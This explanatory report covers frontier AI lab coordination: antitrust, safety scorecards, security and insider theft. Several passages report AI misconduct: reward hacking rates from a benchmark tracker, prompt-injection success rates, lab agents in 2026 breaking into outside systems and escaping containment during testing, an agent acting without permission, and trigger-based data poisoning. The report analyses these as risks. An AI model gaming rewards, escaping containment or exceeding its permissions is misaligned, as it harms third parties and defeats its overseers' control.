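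OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, instead proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. These limits could work alongside a delay between generations, but the two leading labs were still making separate proposals eleven weeks after agreeing that they should pace frontier development.

The White House has since set deadlines for the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee meet by the same date. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun working with outside evaluators before these deadlines were set, so whether xAI and Meta meet them will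 be a better test of the Accord.

### Whether the law stands in the way

Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination need the government's help because they may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a promise by rivals to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of what the labs might want to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already warned that fear of prosecution might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

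Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from several antitrust officials who think the labs exaggerate the antitrust risk of cooperating on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. One of his predecessors, Jonathan Kanter, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. In 2014 the government issued guidance to reassure companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, and it could do the same for AI.

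The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Telling a rival about a dangerous flaw resembles sharing information on cyberattacks, but agreeing on when to train the next model does not. Mondaq notes that the 2014 guidance doesn't settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI said its talks with Anthropic and DeepMind needed no waiver, which makes sense if the labs weren't discussing a slowdown.

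A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give an antitrust exemption to companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Senators tried to attach such a measure to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). As Bloomberg describes it, the exemption would cover warnings between labs but not limits on the pace of development.

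Regulators could still reduce the uncertainty about pacing without a new law. An article in Lawfare suggests they announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety work against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A lab could find out how much the law prevents by submitting a narrow plan, such as a common waiting period with outside verification.

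### Labs outside the agreements

No Chinese developer signed the Accord, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, which gives Chinese labs an obvious reason for suspicion. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also thinks Chinese labs are too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down. If he is right, American labs could hold back for a few weeks and stay ahead, but a delay of 12 to 18 months would give Chinese labs much more time to catch up.

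Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a different problem. The Accord's signatories promised to monitor their models during deployment, but a developer can't monitor a copy on somebody else's computer or withdraw it after discovering a danger. An agreement among the leading labs could delay the release of such a model only if its developer had joined, and it could do nothing about models already released.

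Smaller companies also have reason to fear the agreements. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents would be protecting themselves from competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology firms.

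Compulsory audits fit this charge best. An audit costs roughly the same whether a lab has 100 researchers or 3,000, so a small lab pays much more per researcher. Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, could easily afford one. Lawmakers could limit the harm to entrants by exempting labs well behind the frontier.

A speed limit that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, helps followers instead of the leader, because the leader has to wait while followers can keep working until they catch up. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they comply with safety rules. These positions are hard to explain if he only wants protection from competitors. But a two-week wait is too short to hurt Anthropic much, so the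 rule is weak evidence of how far the company would go if waiting put its lead at risk.

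## Safety practices at established labs and at newer entrants

Audits and other rules that cost small companies the most are easier to defend if established labs are more careful than newer entrants, and by most published measures they are. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which rank in the top two on two of the three main scorecards, ran the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

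The established labs in this comparison are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The newer entrants are xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which all started in 2023. Alibaba and Z.ai are harder to place, because they are older than the newer entrants but approached the frontier later than the established labs.

### How the companies score

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, graded nine companies in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, where a C is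 worth 2.0 and an A 4.0.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, scoring 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not address and 100% on one it meets in full. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

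The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Only some of the indicators bear directly on safety, such as whether the company names the outsiders who tested the model before release. The index also scores disclosure of matters such as how much water the training used.

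| Company | Safety index, 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | Transparency group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | Middle |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | Middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | None published | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | None published | Middle |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | None published | Middle |
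| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | None published | Bottom |

The three entrants have the three lowest scores in the safety index, averaging 0.48 compared with 2.07 for the four incumbents. The gap has widened since the previous edition in December 2025, when xAI and DeepSeek each had a D. Meta has since risen from D to D+, but OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C.

A company can rank first and still score poorly. One of the six areas covers how a company prepares for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including its plans for keeping such systems under control. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest grade in this area, a D+, while Meta and all three entrants have an F. Anthropic's best grade in any area is a B+, for sharing information.

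The other two scorecards separate incumbents from entrants less clearly. Google DeepMind's framework scores only four points higher than xAI's, and it scores lower on governance (who decides, and who checks the decision), with 11% against xAI's 16%. The published frameworks of two start-ups, Magic (coding) and Cohere (business software), score 11% and 8%.

DeepSeek falls in the same middle group as OpenAI and Anthropic on transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30 points out of 100, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI average about 40. IBM, with 95, and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, are the clear leaders. None of the three is a frontier lab, and they sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big AI companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

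### What the scores reward

Five of the nine companies in the safety index answered the survey, and they took the top five places. The four that didn't answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the bottom four. This is partly because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. xAI had answered in earlier editions, and its failure to answer this time may explain part of its fall from fourth place to seventh. But refusing to answer questions about safety is also worrying conduct if few outsiders have any other way to learn the answers.

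Effort affects the transparency scores in the same way. Seven companies wrote their own disclosure reports, and Wan and his co-authors had to compile reports for the other six. The top three scorers all wrote their own, and none of the bottom three did. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed many of the indicators and added companies, so not all of the fall comes from companies becoming more secretive. The models they scored are old by now, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 among them.

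A bigger problem is that published documents can differ from what a company does. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on tests and known risks that developers often publish with a new model, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework had set thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version a month later. Conversely, a careful lab that publishes little could score too low.

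Anthropic's 34% is for an earlier version of its policy, which still promised a pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The experts who graded the new version for the Future of Life Institute gave it a B− and still ranked it above the other frameworks, although one of them thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

Some graders also have ties to the companies. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third of the 12. Kevin Klyman, second author on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after he and his colleagues had finished the scores. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few people can assess AI companies.

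### What the labs do before a release

Specific practices are more informative than overall grades. The table summarises what reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026.

| Company | Safety framework | Its own tests for dangerous capabilities | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published; the most detailed | Strong on automated AI research and on scheming by the model | Few; no independent audit |
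| OpenAI | Published; leaders can overrule the safety group | Cover the widest range of risks | Extensive; some finished only after wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Published; unclear who can halt a release | Documented in somewhat less detail | Paid testers; no formal audit |
| Meta | Published; thresholds not disclosed | More than before; none for manipulation | More than before; rewards for reporting serious flaws |
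| xAI | Published; no defined decision-maker | Large gaps, including automated AI research | No audit or oversight body |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | None | Little or nothing to assess | Little or nothing to assess |

The incumbents do more in every column. Their lead in testing is harder to dismiss than their lead in written policies, because a company can write a policy in a week but needs skilled people and computing time to test whether a model can conduct AI research or deceive its developer. The incumbents also publish their findings more regularly. For example, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentions the system card that OpenAI issued with its GPT-6.2 models.

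Some gaps are industry-wide. None of the nine companies ran an experiment to measure how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous, such as make a weapon. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access.

Established labs do some of their outside testing because governments ask for it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. Officials had less reason to intervene with companies with weaker models.

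How much an entrant's poor practices matter also depends on how capable its models are. Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems acting on their own or copying themselves, on the grounds that research into these dangers is immature. That may be acceptable for a company well behind the frontier. Anthropic's Mythos, by contrast, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A lab with a C+ and a model that capable could pose more danger than a lab with an F and a much weaker model. The scorecards grade precautions, and nobody has combined them with a measure of how dangerous each company's models are.

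Good practices are also spread across the companies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 51%, compared with 34% for the best existing one. On governance, the combined framework would score 75% and Anthropic, the leader, scores 49%, so some of the provisions Anthropic lacks must come from lower-scoring companies. This is a modest argument for several labs, as long as they copy one another's precautions.

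Labs also copy each other in relaxing safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, some citing what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. If an incumbent's precautions depend on those of its rivals, a careless entrant can make the industry less safe even if its own models never cause harm, as long as it is close enough to the frontier for incumbents to count it as a competitor.

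### How the models behave

Tests of finished models avoid some of the bias towards documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places.

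This matches the scorecards so far, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models came first on another benchmark, which measures how often an attacker can take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Attackers succeeded against them less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. A company can evidently be very good at preventing one kind of failure and poor at preventing another, or take more care over its flagship than over a cheaper model.

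Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model still did badly, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a reason for other groups to repeat the tests, particularly those on which OpenAI came first.

### The break-ins of 2026

The safety index does not reflect the year's most serious failures, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The experts graded the companies, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

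The break-ins happened while the labs were testing models, before any customer was involved. Safety practices built around the release date offer little protection against harm at that stage, a gap that the experts who graded the companies in June had already pointed out. Only OpenAI had told them how its outside evaluations related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

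The incidents could mean that incumbents fail more often than entrants, or that they run more tests and report more of what goes wrong. To illustrate the second possibility with invented numbers, suppose an incumbent runs 10,000 risky tests and a model escapes in one of every 1,000. It has 10 escapes, detects nine and publishes all nine. An entrant runs 2,000 such tests and a model escapes in one of every 200. It also has 10 escapes, but it detects three and publishes one. The incumbent has nine times as many published incidents, although its tests are one-fifth as likely to end in an escape.

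Public counts of AI incidents also don't adjust for how much AI is used. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, and links the rise to wider use of AI. Without knowing how much use grew, nobody can tell whether the systems became more or less reliable.

Anthropic's case fits the reporting explanation fairly well, because the company itself found that its models had caused the breaches. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because a company that is attacked knows about it, and the incident might have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing. Doing more testing also doesn't excuse tests that harm outside parties. The incumbents were running highly capable agents in environments that failed to contain them, and labs with more dangerous systems need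 stronger containment than others do.

A lab's incident record probably depends as much on how capable its models are as on how careful its staff are. An agent has to be very good at hacking to break into a well-defended company, so an entrant with weaker models could have worse containment and still have a clean record. At least one company outside the incumbents has had a related problem. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and one reviewer thought the company had handled it properly. Comparing failure rates would require each lab to report how many agents it had run, what abilities and access they had, and how many had gone wrong.

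### Whether talent explains the difference

Having more capable people could plausibly make a lab safer, since somebody has to design the difficult tests. But the companies with the most AI talent also differ from the others in age, revenue, country, openness and their founders' views. Even a simple statistical model that included talent and these five differences would have to estimate seven numbers, counting the baseline, from nine companies, so almost any explanation would fit.

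A lab's country can also affect its safety rating. Z.ai and Alibaba are older than the three entrants but score well below the American incumbents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. The 2026 edition attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to those rules. Some of what looks like a company's own caution may therefore be legal compliance. The same is true in America, where California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. A small entrant may lack a framework simply because no law requires one.

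In Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, which lowers the scores of companies that release their weights. But outsiders can examine open-weight models without permission. This adds little to a company's score on the scorecards, although it matters a great deal if the aim is to let people outside the labs check their work.

Hiring expensive researchers has not been enough to give Meta good safety practices. It made some of the largest reported pay offers in the industry, yet its overall safety grade is a D+, and its transparency score fell by 29 points in a year, to about half its earlier level. Reviewers also criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the safety index after its 2025 hiring drive, so the new staff may have helped. But the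 reviewers credited a more detailed framework and better rewards for finding flaws, and a small team could achieve both.

The work a lab assigns its talented people may matter more than how many it has. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but they raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades slightly because each has a dedicated one. Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he started xAI, which suggests that founders' stated views are not a reliable guide to their labs' safety practices.

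Anthropic is the clearest exception to the idea that new entrants are careless. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as a central purpose, when Google and OpenAI were already established. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first company to try out a safety framework did so in September 2023. That company was Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own frameworks. A rule that kept new companies away from the frontier in 2021 might have delayed one of the industry's main safety practices. But it would also have kept out a company that, by 2026, was an incumbent and had serious failures.

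## Theft, leaks and insiders

A thief who has a copy of a lab's model can strip out the lab's precautions. People who favour having few labs often argue that it would leave thieves fewer targets. How far that is true depends on what a thief wants, because some of a lab's most valuable property is stored on a few servers and some is knowledge held by hundreds of employees.

### What there is to steal

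A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain most of what the lab paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

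Weights are also the easiest of these secrets to guard. A frontier model fills terabytes of storage, so a thief has to move a conspicuous amount of data. Most employees who work with a model never need to read its weights directly, and a lab can give them an interface that lets them use the model without copying it. The lab mainly has to guard the computers that hold copies. Merging labs could reduce the number of these computers if the merged lab trained and stored fewer models.

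RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had been giving its weights to approved researchers when someone posted a copy online.

Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole two years' worth of methods could get the same performance from an eighth of the computing power.

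Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors see no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a short conversation. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen training methods are of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang could run stolen weights, but it could do little with stolen training methods except sell them. A rival lab could apply those methods to every model it built afterwards. Spreading AI talent among more organisations therefore increases the number that could use stolen methods.

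Some know-how exists only in people's heads, including the memory of which experiments failed, and merging labs doesn't reduce the number of people who might leak it. Suppose three labs have 300 researchers each, and everyone in a lab knows one secret that the other labs don't. Then 300 people could leak each secret. If the labs merged and shared everything, any of the 900 could leak all three. But if the labs had independently discovered the same secret, 900 people could already leak it, and merging wouldn't change that number.

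### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss lab security usually refer to the five security levels (SLs) that RAND defined in 2024, each matched to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
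| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a criminal syndicate but much better access. RAND put them at the same level because stopping either requires about the same investment. RAND promises less at SL5 than at the other levels, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these attacks.

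Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors define a parallel scale for methods, and a lab may aim for a different level on it. They think most frontier developers might already have the measures for the two lowest levels. Level 3 requires formal compartments, closer monitoring of employees and controls on copying data, and they expect companies could manage it without changing drastically. Levels 4 and 5 might need government help and years of preparation. The researchers based these judgements on a literature search and the opinions of 20 experts, mostly security specialists. They began consulting the experts in 2025 and did not inspect the labs.

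The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the labs don't publish their security levels, and says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's standard for SL2, the second-lowest level, requires weights to stay on servers, so a lab that keeps them on laptops doesn't meet it, however secure its data centres are.

SL5 is still mostly a plan. A group of specialists released the first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Researchers who devised RAND's security levels have proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in an essay for the think tank IFP. This evidence makes it unwise to assume that any lab could stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

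### Fewer targets or a richer one

Suppose three labs each have a 10% chance of being breached over some period, and the breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Merging the labs lowers that chance only if the merged lab's risk is below 27%.

That comparison is right if a single breach does all the damage, as it might if every lab has a model that could help someone build a weapon. But a breach of the merged lab may expose more secrets. If each of the three labs holds one unit of secrets that the others lack, they lose a total of 0.3 units on average. A merged lab would lose all three units in a breach, so its expected loss is lower only if its chance of a breach is below 10%. Real labs' secrets partly overlap, which puts the break-even point between 10% and 27%.

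Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its authors call a rough research note, gives reasons why merging labs could lower or raise security risk. A merged lab would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably access to the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. Some of the risk would also grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a large enough merged lab could be at greater risk than several smaller labs.

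The authors think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more tempting to thieves, and they can't say which effect would be larger. They expect the answer to depend on the thief. Better defences would shut out many weaker groups, but China has the resources and a strong motive to keep trying. Merging labs might therefore do more to keep weapons-relevant models from small groups than to preserve an American lead. A government could also provide or require strong security at several labs, which would remove much of the advantage of merging them.

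The risk of insider leaks weakens the case for merging labs. Suppose each researcher has a 1 in 3,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year. The chance of at least one such leak is about 9.5% for a lab of 300 researchers and about 26% for 900 researchers, whether they work for three employers or one. A merger reduces this risk only if the new employer screens and monitors researchers better, or gives each of them access to less information.

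Labs also differ in how secure they are. If two labs each have a 5% risk of a breach and a careless third has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one breach is 37%. Merging the two careful labs into one with a 5% risk lowers that chance only to 33.5%, while cutting the careless lab's risk to 5% lowers it to 14%. The careless lab may have a weaker model that is less worth stealing, but if it is at the frontier, improving its security is much better than merging the other two.

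As with accidents, shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of a merger. AI developers use much of the same open-source software, and the experts in Brass-Gershovich's study rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs. If 4 percentage points of each lab's 10% risk come from a flaw that would expose all three labs, the chance of at least one breach is about 21% instead of 27%.

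### A year of uploads from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service, and continued for about a year. He took technology for building an AI supercomputer rather than a finished model. The files included designs for Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026).

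Ding was meanwhile looking for work in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said a young Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer and that he started another company himself in 2023. He didn't tell Google about either. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge several times to make it look like he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

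A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of this. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, because he thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s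 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he is appealing.

Weak internal security best explains Ding's theft from Google. RAND places controls that flag large transfers to personal accounts at security level 3, and Google had many chances to notice over a year. Concentration explains little, except that a company of Google's size had many valuable designs for one engineer to copy. Ding wanted to start his own business, so merging Google with its American rivals would not have removed his motive.

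### The engineer who left xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024, straight from a doctorate at Stanford (Keegan, *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*). By xAI's account, he sold about $7 million of the company's shares in the summer of 2025. xAI says he copied confidential files on 25 July, the day he completed the second sale, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), dated 28 August, accused him of theft of trade secrets, breach of his confidentiality agreement, computer misuse and fraud. xAI also claims that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

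At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. The lawyer worried that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself, because Li also faced a criminal investigation (Bloomberg Law, *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe*, 2025).

xAI sued OpenAI separately that month. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version on 15 June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports that the amended claim relied largely on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI says that he never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets.

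If xAI's account of Li is accurate, leaving for a competitor gave him a reason to take the files, and xAI's weak security let him copy them. Employees of a single project would have no domestic rival to take secrets to, but they could still sell them abroad.

Judge Lin's reasoning also makes know-how much harder to protect than files. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she described questions about a candidate's past work as a routine part of hiring and warned that ruling otherwise could make employers liable whenever they asked such a question. Much know-how will therefore keep moving between labs without anyone copying a document.

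### AI agents and copied answers

Labs now have to guard against their own models as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with wide access to a lab's files may reveal secrets to employees who aren't allowed to see them. An attacker could also plant training data that makes a model leak secrets in response to a particular trigger.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the clearest case of infiltration in 2026, makes these warnings harder to dismiss. An agent might use the same skills to steal secrets from the lab that runs it. The immediate cause of the attack was weak containment, so having fewer labs would help only if the remaining ones contained their agents better. A lab's agents may also all be copies of one model with the same fault, whereas its employees have different motives.

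A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions through an ordinary customer account and training its own model on the answers. Locked doors and staff vetting don't prevent this, because the lab is selling those answers. A lab can look for suspicious accounts, but it sees only its own customers. Several labs could spot a campaign sooner by pooling what they find, which is one reason for the Senate proposal to let them share information about Chinese attempts to steal data. A single project that sold no public access would prevent this kind of copying entirely, but it would also keep its best systems from everyone else.

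### What secrecy costs safety research

On the scale for methods, much of the extra protection comes from compartments, which limit each employee to part of the work. At level 2, teams informally restrict sensitive research to those who need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive ones.

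Safety researchers often need to see how different parts of a system affect each other. Suppose a lab divides its work into five compartments, and a danger arises from the combination of two of them. A reviewer with access to two compartments can examine one of the ten possible pairs, and a reviewer with access to three can examine three. Under a strict level 5 rule, no reviewer could examine any pair. Compartments had a similar effect at wartime Oak Ridge, where workers unknowingly stored uranium in dangerous quantities.

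A lab could exempt its safety team from the compartments, but the team's members would then be the lab's most valuable people for a spy to recruit. Outside evaluators pose the same problem. Each additional person who understands the whole system increases the chance of finding a safety problem, but also the risk of a leak.

Secrecy also slows safety research by limiting publication. Level 4 includes reviews of what employees publish and strict rules on foreign travel. Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, as an example of a method worth stealing. They note that it would have made a developer's models both more useful and better aligned, meaning better at doing what people intend. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017. A lab applying level 4 today might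 well hold back a comparable discovery, and its competitors would then build less controllable models.

Vetting has a different drawback. Level 5 calls for government clearance or something equivalent, and the United States generally grants security clearances only to citizens. Such a rule would have kept out Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence, but it would also keep out every honest foreign researcher in a field that recruits worldwide, and some of them would take their skills to a foreign lab. Citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty either, since Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who both spied at wartime Los Alamos, were Americans. Checking individuals for undisclosed business interests would have been a more precise way to catch Ding.

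Some measures against leaks could also silence warnings. One technique at level 4 is the canary trap, in which a lab gives employees slightly different versions of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy. The trap works equally well against someone who sends the document to a regulator because it describes a hidden danger. Whistleblower protection already appears at level 2, and a lab that adopted the higher levels would have to make sure the surveillance didn't undermine that protection.

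The 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors consulted disagreed about whether such measures are worth the expense. Most people on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how well the measures would stop spies than how much they would hinder safety work.

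Labs can avoid part of the conflict by protecting some secrets more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Its researchers could still discuss their work with each other and publish much of it, while a finished model would be hard to steal. But safety researchers who study a model's inner workings need close access to its weights, so the lab would have to let them work inside the secure area.

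## Whether researchers in a few labs come to think alike

Secrecy also limits whom researchers can argue with. A researcher who can discuss an unreleased model with only a few dozen colleagues relies on them to notice her mistakes, and they may share her training and her hopes for the model. People who worry about this often call it groupthink, but the word covers several different problems, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

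### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain disasters such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He thought this was more likely when the group is cut off from outsiders and its leader has already announced a preference. Some members may also act as "mindguards", who keep awkward information from the rest.

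Later research supports only part of this. Janis worked mainly from famous failures, so he knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for its causes. In experiments, close-knit groups have not reliably made worse decisions than other groups, although leaders who push their own view early tend to cut discussion short. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller criticised the theory as too deterministic and thought laboratory studies left out the circumstances in which real groups work. An AI lab with close, like-minded staff may therefore still make good decisions.

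Groupthink describes a single group reaching a decision together, while the concern about AI labs is broader. Different labs may choose the same technical methods and study the same risks, and their staff may share beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Any of these could be true without the others; for example, two labs could build nearly identical models and disagree completely about the danger.

### Whether labs choose the same methods

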